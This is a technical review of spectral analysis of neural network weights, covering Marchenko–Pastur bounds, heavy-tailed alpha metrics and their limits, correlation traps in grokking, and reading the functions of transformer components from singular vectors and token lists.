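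Take a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. Researchers usually study the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the eigenvalues of a large matrix fill a range with sharp edges:

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

Between these edges, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a density of eigenvalues at λ proportional to √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ. For N = 4M and σ = 1, √(M/N) is 0.5, so the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. For a square matrix with σ = 1, they range from 0 to 4. The entries need not be Gaussian, as long as very large ones are rare enough. In a matrix of finite size, the largest eigenvalue varies slightly around the upper edge, so tests allow a small margin.

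In a trained layer, the σ of the random part is unknown. The variance of all the entries overestimates σ² because it includes whatever the layer has learned. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) instead uses the median squared singular value, which a few outliers hardly affect, and divides it by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix the divisor is 2, but the median eigenvalue of a square random matrix is only about 0.65σ², so the estimate is about a third of the true variance. With the standard formula for the upper edge, about 31% of the eigenvalues of pure noise would then count as outliers. Running the same code on a random matrix of the same shape would reveal the error. The paper cautions that its threshold is only approximate for trained weights.

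### What shuffling can separate

With N = 4M and σ = 1, an eigenvalue of 9 is far above the upper edge of 2.25. It may come from learned structure, but it may also have other causes. The table shows three ways to produce such an eigenvalue in a random matrix with 400 rows and 100 columns, and what happens when all the entries are randomly shuffled.

| Change to the random matrix | Largest eigenvalue | After shuffling |
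|---|---|---|
| None | about 2.25 | about 2.25 |
| Add 0.28 or −0.28 to each entry, in a pattern set by its row and column | about 9 | about 2.4 |
| Set one entry to 56 | about 9 | about 9 |
| Add 0.28 to every entry | about 9 | about 9 |

In the pattern in the second row of the table, half the rows and half the columns of the matrix have a plus sign, and the others have a minus sign. Each entry increases by 0.28 if its row and column signs match and decreases by 0.28 otherwise. These changes are small compared with the noise, so they would barely show in a histogram of the weights. Shuffling the entries destroys the pattern because it depends on their arrangement. The other two outliers survive shuffling because one comes from a single extreme entry, which stays extreme wherever it lands, and the other comes from the mean of the matrix, which doesn't change.

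Hodgkinson and Mahoney, in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), note that a long tail of large eigenvalues can come from strong correlations between weights, from a heavy-tailed distribution of the individual weights, or from both. Comparing the spectrum before and after shuffling the weights shows how much of the tail depends on their arrangement.

### Heavy tails and the exponent alpha

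In many trained layers, the large eigenvalues form a continuous tail instead of a few separate outliers. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Martin and Mahoney, describes five main types of spectrum. In the last, the tail is so heavy that a Marchenko–Pastur curve is difficult or impossible to fit. Martin and Mahoney think a heavier tail indicates stronger correlations among the weights. They believe these correlations limit a network's complexity, much as an explicit penalty on the weights would, and they call the theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation.

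To measure the tail, one fits a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α) above some starting point λmin. If α is 2, doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter. If α is 4, it cuts it to a sixteenth, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. For n eigenvalues at or above λmin, the standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

For example, if the five largest eigenvalues are 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 and λmin is 10, the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues divided by λmin add up to 2.67, and α is 1 + 5/2.67, or 2.87. WeightWatcher, Martin's open-source tool, automatically chooses the λmin that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.

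The theory predicts that networks with smaller α generalise better, down to a limit near 2. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) reports α between 2 and 4 in 70% to 80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures, and below 2 in another 10% to 20%.

### Alpha and the accuracy of public networks

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested whether these statistics track accuracy. They computed the statistics from the weights of hundreds of public pretrained models and compared them with the models' previously reported test accuracies. They trained no networks and used no input data. They split each convolutional layer into one matrix per position in the filter grid, so a layer with 3×3 filters gives nine matrices. Each matrix contains the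 weights from every input channel to every output channel at one position.

They compared several statistics, averaged over each network's layers. Two were the logarithms of norms: the Frobenius norm, which adds up all the eigenvalues, and the spectral norm, which is the largest eigenvalue. (Both are squared norms of W.) A third, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. Lower values of all three should mean a better network. The table shows R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit accounts for:

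| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The spectral norm did best in two series and weighted alpha in the other two, including the largest. These series are a weak test because each has only four to six networks, which differ mainly in depth. Deeper networks in such series are usually more accurate, so any statistic that changes steadily with depth will fit well. A broader comparison covered 108 networks from 17 architectures, but it included only architectures in which the statistics were positively correlated with test error, so it can't show how often the relation fails or reverses.

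The OpenAI language models GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but GPT was trained on poorer data. Weighted alpha, for which lower is better, was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, so it ranked the worse model first. Unusually small norms in many of GPT's layers had lowered its score. Plain α ranked the models correctly. Many of GPT's layers had an α above 6, and some reached 12, while none in GPT2-small exceeded 6.

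Martin and colleagues recommend plain α for spotting poorly trained networks and weighted α for ranking good ones. This is plausible, but they settled on it after seeing the results, and the evidence that plain α spots poor training comes mainly from this pair of models and one ResNet before and after compression. Among the larger GPT2 models, average α hardly changed with size, at 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large one and 3.81 for the largest.

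They also advise caution when comparing different architectures. The deepest ResNet and the DenseNets are all accurate classifiers, but α stayed near 2 through most layers of the ResNet, while in the DenseNets it varied erratically and reached about 8.

### Simpson's paradox

Differences in depth can reverse the ranking. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting generalisation. The classifiers were grouped by depth, and those in the same group differed only in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

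Among the 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers, lower α went with higher accuracy within every group, as the theory predicts. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, lower α went with lower accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose two shallow networks have α = 2.4 with 90% accuracy and α = 2.8 with 88%, and two deep ones have α = 3.4 with 95% and α = 3.8 with 93%. At each depth, the network with lower α is more accurate. But the deep networks have both higher α and higher accuracy than the shallow ones, so α and accuracy are positively correlated across all four.

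By contrast, the spectral norm showed the expected relation to accuracy only in the pooled data. Learning theory suggests that smaller norms should mean better generalisation, but within the groups, networks with larger norms tended to be more accurate. Among the contest's other 96 networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10, neither statistic's relation to accuracy reversed between the groups and the pooled data.

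Martin and Mahoney reply that α reflects training settings and the norm reflects large changes in architecture, so the two should be combined. Weighted alpha combines them, and with it the paradox disappeared from the contest data. However, weighted alpha also ranked GPT above GPT2-small. Someone choosing between two models of different depth and unknown quality may therefore get opposite answers from the two statistics. Looking for layers with abnormally small norms would help, since those caused the error with GPT, but it doesn't show which statistic to trust in general.

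### How sensitive the fit is

The estimate of α depends heavily on where the tail begins. Suppose the layer with eigenvalues 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 also has eigenvalues of 5, 6, 7 and 8. Lowering λmin from 10 to 5 adds these four to the tail and changes α from 2.87 to 2.26. Choosing the λmin that fits best removes the analyst's discretion, but two values can fit almost equally well. In one layer of VGG16 that Martin and Mahoney present as a nearly ideal case, the best λmin was near the peak of the distribution, so the fitted tail included much of the spectrum. A starting point further out was also a local optimum, though its fit was worse.

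The estimate of α also has a sampling error of roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail, so it is less precise for small layers. With n = 50 and α = 3, the error is about 0.28, even if λmin is correct and the tail follows a power law. Differences like those between the GPT2 models are too small to interpret without an error estimate.

The method is also least precise for the layers it flags as undertrained. Martin, Peng and Mahoney say the estimate works very well for α between 2 and 4, while *Diffract* (2026), which applies α to language models adapted to new domains, gives a range of 1.5 to 3.5. Martin, Peng and Mahoney argue that a fit can still distinguish a large α from a small one when the exact value is unreliable. That supports the contrast between GPT and GPT2-small, but not a ranking based on small differences in average α. In the contest study, Martin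 and Mahoney excluded layers with an α of 8 or more from the average, so a network's score could improve because one layer's α rose to 8 or more.

A good fit doesn't prove that the tail is a power law either. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) notes that a power law with an exponential cut-off fits at least as well, which is always the case because the plain power law is a special case of the cut-off form. The two fits can give different exponents for the same layer, so exponents from different networks should be compared only if they were fitted with the same form of curve and the same rule for choosing λmin.

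### Why alpha should be near 2

The link between α and accuracy began as an observation. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive it from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems by averaging over their many parts. They call the theory semi-empirical because its formulas require each layer's measured spectrum. In this theory, α = 2 is the boundary between good generalisation and overfitting.

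They tested the theory's assumptions on a small three-layer network and reported excellent agreement. α also agreed well with a second measure of layer quality derived from the theory, in both the small network and large public ones. This second result is weaker evidence because both measures come from the same spectrum and could agree even if neither predicts accuracy.

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) addresses the question using free energy, a Bayesian score that is better when a network fits the data and when many similar settings of its weights also fit. The paper works out which spectral shapes optimise a version of this score. It assumes that trained weights have a particular heavy-tailed spectrum and supports this with measurements on large networks.

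### Correlation traps and late overfitting

SETOL also treats outliers that survive shuffling as a warning. Martin and Hinrichs call them correlation traps and expect them to harm generalisation. The name is slightly misleading, since shuffling removes correlations that depend on the arrangement of the weights. The surviving outliers come from a non-zero mean or a few extreme entries, as the table of random matrices shows.

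Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, looked for traps in a network that they trained for far longer than usual. It had two hidden layers of 200 units, and they trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They named this late failure "anti-grokking", in contrast to grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones.

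Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, extended the study. The table gives their averages over several runs for the two hidden layers:

| Training steps | State of the network | α, layer 1 | α, layer 2 | Traps, layer 1 | Traps, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Fits only the training examples | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | Best test accuracy | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
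| 10 million | Test accuracy has collapsed | 0.9 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 1 |

The first and last states both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, but their weights are clearly different. The collapse could be detected from α and the traps without any test data, whereas the weight norm and three other measures from the grokking literature did not reliably identify it.

The results fit the theory less well in other respects. At the best test accuracy, the average α was 2.9, not 2. The 2026 paper reports that α fell below 2 just after accuracy dropped, so α would detect the drop but not predict it. The two versions also disagree about traps at peak accuracy, with the 2025 table listing one in each layer and the 2026 table listing none. With weight decay, the collapse was very slight, but the layers still had two traps and one trap respectively, so a trap doesn't show that a network has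 failed badly.

The second experiment used a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Its test accuracy also collapsed after long training, and traps appeared again. This time α rose, reaching 3.14 in one layer, instead of falling below 2. Prakash and Martin attribute this to a different kind of failure, in which the network forgets what it had learned. If so, α alone can't identify a collapse, because it may rise or fall.

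Simpler statistics might detect the traps as well. Prakash and Martin describe a trap as a disturbance that greatly shifts the mean of the weights, but their comparison measures included neither the mean nor the largest weight. Recording both for every layer would show whether the spectrum adds anything.

The scaling symmetry of ReLU networks is another possible source of traps. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it adds a row of extreme entries to the weight matrix, which would produce outliers that survive shuffling. Weight decay discourages such imbalances, but the runs with the most traps were trained without it. Balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing norms before the test would rule out this source.

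### Tests on current language models

Prakash and Martin also ran WeightWatcher on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight language models. They found correlation traps and an unusually large number of layers with α below 2, and suggested, without testing it, that these may harm performance in unpredictable ways. An analyst could test this by removing the surviving outliers from one layer at a time and measuring the effect on the model's answers, with equally large random changes as a control. Without such a test, α below 2 is only weak evidence of a fault, because the 2019 survey found it in 10% to 20% of ordinary pretrained matrices.

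*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that altered the largest singular values of language models and compared the effects with those of matched control changes. The models were sensitive to changes in this small part of the spectrum. The paper treats α only as a descriptive correlate and relies mainly on the inverse participation ratio, which measures how strongly a vector is concentrated on a few of its entries.

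Tracing a model's origin may be a more established use of α. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) used rank correlation to compare the α values of corresponding layers in models with 7 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned from the same base formed clear groups, and descendants of Llama-2-7B could be distinguished from those of CodeLlama-7B. The pattern of α across layers evidently survives many kinds of fine-tuning. This makes it useful for identifying a model's base, but also suggests that α may reveal little about what fine-tuning changed.

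### Information in small singular values

The Marchenko–Pastur range also has a lower edge, and singular values below it are as unexpected as those above the upper edge. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined both ends of the range in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. They had earlier linked departures from random-matrix predictions to the parts of a network that learn features.

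All three models are transformers, which consist of repeated blocks. In each block, query, key and value matrices control how words exchange information, and an attention-output matrix processes the result. Up- and down-projection matrices then transform each word's representation separately. BERT's up-projection has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so N = 4M and a random matrix of this shape would have no eigenvalues below 0.25σ². For a random square matrix, the range of eigenvalues starts at zero, so a square weight matrix can't have outliers at the lower end.

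Staats and colleagues found many large outliers in the query, key and value matrices, while the attention-output matrices were close to the prediction for random matrices. In BERT and Pythia, the up-projections had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. To check whether these outliers reflected the data, they ran text through the models, computed the principal components of each layer's inputs, and compared the input direction of every singular value with its closest component. In one of BERT's up-projections, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 at both ends and was much lower in between. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.12.

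In Pythia, the large outliers aligned with the data within the first 1,000 training steps, but the small ones aligned only late in training. This is probably because a layer can learn to suppress a direction as well as amplify one. All singular values of a non-square matrix start well above zero, so shrinking one weakens the layer's response to that direction relative to the others.

The researchers then tested whether the small values matter. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Removing the smallest values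 changes a matrix less than removing larger ones, so this is strong evidence that the smallest values contain useful information.

One earlier study found small singular values essential, while another found that removing them improved performance. Staats and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing them depends on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning stores information in the directions with small singular values, and warn that compressing a model by removing these values might also undo its alignment training.

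The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the removal comes first, the remaining weights can adjust during fine-tuning to compensate, as they do when a pruned network is retrained, but they can't if the removal comes last. A fairer comparison would include some further training of the second network after the removal. The warning about alignment is also an extrapolation, since the experiment measured only accuracy on the questions.

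Singular values inside the random range can also matter. Staats and colleagues trained two small classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. After they removed singular values amounting to 80% of the total in those two layers, the ordinary network still scored 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use fine details of the random layers' output. A layer that matches the Marchenko–Pastur law may therefore be untrained but still essential to the network.

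## Reading what a unit or direction does from its weights

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix amplifies a direction, but not what the direction represents in the network. To interpret it, an analyst has to link the weights to something with a known meaning, such as images that activate a unit or words in a language model's vocabulary.

### Hidden weights in vision networks

The first-layer weights of a vision network apply directly to the colour channels of the image, so one can display them as small pictures. *Visualizing Weights* names three barriers to reading hidden layers the same way. Hidden weights lack context, as described earlier. Many important connections run indirectly through other units. A hidden layer also has far too many channels to display.

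To give the weights context, Voss and colleagues label each unit with a generated image that strongly excites it. They can also label each position in a filter with an image generated for the weighted combination of input channels at that position. For a unit that detects cars, these images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. One image per position can mislead, however, if the unit responds to several different things there.

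To reduce the number of weights, they use non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that exposed weight banding. For example, six units in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Two patterns of input channels, one for fine texture and one for coarse, account for much of the weights between these units and an earlier layer.

In a simplified case, a unit reads four channels, two that detect fine texture and two that detect coarse texture. Its weights are (0.8, 0.4, −0.6, −0.3) on the left of the filter and (−0.8, −0.4, 0.6, 0.3) on the right. With the patterns H = (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) and L = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3), the left side is H − L and the right side is L − H. A unit that compares top and bottom uses the same patterns, with H − L in the upper positions and L − H in the lower ones. The analyst then has to understand two patterns and their arrangement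 instead of every weight of every unit.

Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers to study indirect connections. One unit detects a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs come from units that distinguish black and white from colour. The multiplied weights show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre. This method fails when excitation and inhibition cancel, as in the boundary detector described earlier.

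Factorisation produces patterns that don't correspond to steps in the computation, because the network applies its activation function to units, not to patterns. When applied to a boundary detector, the basic method puts fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine detectors into a single pattern. Each analysis also produces its own patterns, so the analyses are hard to combine into an account of the whole network. The article supports its interpretations with pictures and doesn't test them by changing the weights.

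### From a vector to a list of tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers read this vector and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

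Because components write to the residual stream by adding, an analyst can multiply any written vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and a component writes the vector (−1, 0.5):

| Token | Column of the unembedding matrix | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| he | (2, 1) | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |
| she | (−2, 1) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
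| they | (0, −1) | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

If the three tokens were equally likely before, this vector raises the probability of "she" from 33% to 94%. If the component writes the opposite vector, (1, −0.5), "he" becomes the most likely token at 72%. In a real model, the analyst lists the ten or so tokens with the highest scores.

The list describes only the vector's direct effect on the output. Later layers can also read the vector and change the output, and the model rescales the residual stream before the final multiplication, so the scores are approximate. To find which tokens activate a component, one can compare the direction it reads with the model's token embeddings.

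The vector a single MLP neuron writes is its outgoing weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) report that a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues tried to explain neurons by the tokens they promote and generally failed to beat its baseline. Liu and Deng suggest that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short list of tokens describes them.

### Singular vectors as candidate features

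Attention heads lack natural units of this kind. As with the query and key weights, only the product of a head's value and output weights has a fixed meaning. SVD splits this product into pairs of directions, and the head reads along one and writes along the other. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs, and each output direction has a token list. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves the product unchanged, so the pair's sign is arbitrary and an analyst needs to look at both ends of the list.

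Beren Millidge and Sid Black drew attention to this method in a 2022 post, *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) summarise the post as finding that many singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices correspond to coherent clusters of tokens, and that these vectors can be edited. Brown had used a similar approach on vision networks and found that singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than individual units. But the direction with the largest singular value was systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to the texture of fur or hair, which many classes share.

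*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes using the singular directions of MLP matrices instead of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find features in a model's activations. SVD needs no training and works on the model's own weights, so it takes less compute than an autoencoder and avoids its approximation errors.

However, singular vectors must be at right angles, while features need not be. Suppose a head writes two features with equal strength, one promoting French words and one promoting words for food. Their output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and their input directions are at right angles. SVD then finds neither feature. Its first output direction is the sum of the two features' output directions, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each, and its second is their difference. The first token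 list would probably contain French words for food and look coherent, even though the head can write either feature without the other.

Singular directions are also unstable when two singular values are nearly equal, because a small change in the weights can rotate the two directions within their shared plane. SVD can produce only as many directions as the matrix's smaller dimension, but a model can store more features than that. Learned decompositions of weights are designed to avoid these limits.

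A layer may also make little use of a strong direction in its weights if its inputs rarely point along it. Manvi and Tajreen studied this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns and applied SVD to each block. For each output direction, they measured the share of the layer's output on real text that lay along it, then subtracted the share for random directions. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the directions from the blocks scored 0.122 on average, compared with 0.015 for the same number of directions from the whole matrix.

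This comparison is biased towards the blocks. With the default settings there are 36 directions. Those from the whole matrix are at right angles to each other, so their shares add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.028. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide and count the same output several times, and their average of 0.122 is possible only because of this overlap. The neurons are also in an arbitrary order, so the grouping of columns into blocks is arbitrary too. Shuffling the neurons before cutting the matrix would show whether the grouping matters.

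### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so one can compare a direction in its image encoder with the embedding of any phrase. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Weights to Concepts* for 4,096 singular vectors from the last four layers of a CLIP model (16 heads per layer, 64 vectors per head). They took the phrases from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday concepts, and used no images to produce the descriptions.

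Listing the phrases closest to a vector often gives several versions of one idea and misses the rest. For example, a vector for "a red apple" might match only "apple". One algorithm instead picks the closest phrase, subtracts the part of the vector that this phrase explains, and looks for a phrase that matches the remainder. At each step it recalculates the coefficients of all the chosen phrases and keeps them non-negative. It also gives a bonus to phrases that resemble those already chosen, because otherwise the chosen phrases are often unrelated to each other.

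The descriptions can be specific. For the strongest vector of one head, the algorithm chose "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For another it chose "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so the vector apparently represents the number two.

Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on photographs of flowers, pets and birds, and found that each head's singular vectors barely changed. They then applied SVD to the difference between the old and new weights. A language model judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task. The top directions after training on flowers, for instance, had descriptions such as "alpine flowers".

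### What a coherent list proves

The coherence of these descriptions is weak evidence about the vectors, because the algorithm favours related phrases and could assign five of them to a vector with no clear meaning. A better test is to rebuild the vectors from their phrases and use the rebuilt versions in their place. Gentile and colleagues did this for the last layer's singular vectors. They found a negligible loss of accuracy on several classification tasks, though none of the methods they tried could reconstruct every vector perfectly. The rebuilt vectors evidently keep the information those tasks need.

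Token lists have a similar problem when a person chooses them. Among thousands of directions, some lists will seem meaningful by chance, and people can often think of a label after seeing the words. Similar words also tend to have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, so even a random direction can give a list with several related tokens. A fair test applies a fixed rule to every direction and compares the results with those for random vectors.

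Liu and Deng came closer to this with features from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, with one set of weights that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds. Training an autoencoder requires running a lot of text through the model, but one can then interpret its features from the weights alone.

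A feature counted as semantic if the top ten tokens in its list had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the list's scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features met all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. A large language model judged the lists without seeing these results, and its judgments agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

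The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by design. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it hardly changed when they moved the thresholds. The spelling test also favours lists of variants such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" over lists of related words with different spellings.

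A coherent list can also fail to match what a component does. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) listed the tokens most closely associated with everything a head can write. For head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, many of the tokens concerned politics. Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ordinary web text through the model and recorded which tokens each head promoted, but they could not interpret the results meaningfully. They suggest this was because most of the text was unrelated to the heads' top tokens. Their list ranks tokens by the length of a projection, which has no sign, so it also can't show whether the head raises or lowers the probability of political words.

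### Functions that token lists miss

A direction can be useful even if its token list is incoherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent lists of output tokens, but many had coherent lists of input tokens. In later layers the pattern reversed, and over half the features in the last layer had coherent output lists. Early features in this model mostly recognise incoming tokens, so an analyst who looks only at output lists would miss their function. The difference between input and output lists was much smaller in Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to represent incoming and outgoing tokens.

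Other features affect which positions the model attends to. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each visible position, and it attends most to positions whose keys match the query. To find a feature's role in attention, Liu and Deng multiplied the direction it writes by the query and key matrices of the next layer. The match between one feature's query and another's key shows how strongly the first would direct attention to the second. At every depth they found features that concentrate their attention on a few others, and features that attract strong attention from several others.

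Heads also communicate with later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this by comparing the 64-dimensional space one head writes to with the space a later head reads from. To compute their measure, the projection kernel, they find the most closely aligned pair of directions in the two spaces, then the next pair at right angles to it, and so on, and add up the squared cosines of the angles within each pair. Two identical spaces score 64, and two spaces that share 10 directions and are otherwise at right angles score 10. For random spaces in GPT-2 small, their formula gives a mean score of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11. They advise caution in using this baseline for significance tests, because even the pairings closest to random had a noticeably different spread.

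They compared their measure, the projection kernel, with the composition score, an older measure that gives more weight to directions with large singular values. They tested how well each measure picked out heads that earlier research had linked to a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to" and has to continue with "Anna". They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Since the task involves 36 of the 144 heads, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. For connections to the later head's value weights, however, the projection kernel scored 0.289, while a general measure of matrix similarity scored 0.428.

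The measure also revealed that head 7 in layer 4 has unusually strong connections with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it reads information at each position and passes it on at that same position. They ran text through the model and confirmed that each position attends mostly to itself in this head. They don't yet know how much this contributes, because the residual stream already carries the same information forward.

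### Removing and swapping directions

Only an intervention can show that the network uses a direction. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask between 0 and 1. In most matrices, a mask of 1 applies the direction to the real prompt, and a mask of 0 applies it to a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer. In the query–key matrices, a mask of 0 removes the direction instead. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals, with a penalty for every direction left in use.

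They did this separately for the task with two names, for choosing between "he" and "she", and for completing a year so that it is later than another.

| Task | Directions masked out | Divergence from the original predictions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Masking out most of the directions preserved behaviour fairly well on two tasks. On the third, exact match was 0.33, which may be partly because many years are correct answers. The selected directions also reproduced the predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. This agrees with experiments in which Staats and colleagues found useful information in small singular values.

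Some directions seemed well suited to a task but had masks near zero. In the year task, one direction in head 1 of layer 9 gave the most attention to the relevant digits in 91% of prompts, but its mask was about 0.00003. Other directions in the same head did the same job, so this one was probably redundant.

The pronoun task provides a clearer example. The table shows three output directions, with their average activations before the model multiplies them by the singular value:

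| Direction | Top tokens | Singular value | Activation for "he" | Activation for "she" | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |

The direction in layer 11 has a clearly feminine list and by far the largest singular value, but it is almost equally active for both pronouns. Its output differs by only 0.42 (22.07 × 0.019) between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 8.46 for the direction in layer 10. An analyst working from the weights alone would probably have mistakenly chosen the layer 11 direction as the most important.

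The direction in layer 11 may make feminine words more likely in every context, even though its mask is near zero. With a mask of 0, it still receives input from the altered prompt, where its activation is about the same. The experiment therefore shows only that the direction carries almost no information about which pronoun is correct. Setting its output to zero would test whether it has this effect.

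Ahmad and colleagues then swapped the activations of the gender directions. In prompts that called for "he", they replaced each activation with its average for "she", and vice versa, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also repeated the test with the change multiplied by various factors:

| Size of the change | "he" predictions that became "she" | "she" predictions that became "he" |
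|---|---|---|
| Natural (×1) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| ×2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| ×5 | 100% | 100% |

They describe the directions as able to reverse the pronouns with perfect accuracy, but this is true only when the directions are amplified. Amplified changes are weak evidence about normal behaviour, since adding enough of any vector that promotes "she" will eventually make the model choose it. The natural swaps are more informative. On average, the logit of "he" was 2.53 higher than that of "she" in masculine prompts and 2.84 lower in feminine ones, a difference of 5.37. Swapping the directions changed the logits by 3.63 in masculine prompts and 1.83 in feminine ones, or 68% and 34% of that difference. These directions account for a large part of the model's choice, but other parts of the model contribute too, especially when the answer is "she".

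In a more tightly controlled test, Liu and Deng took the text that most activated each semantic feature, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They did the same with a feature of similar length that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

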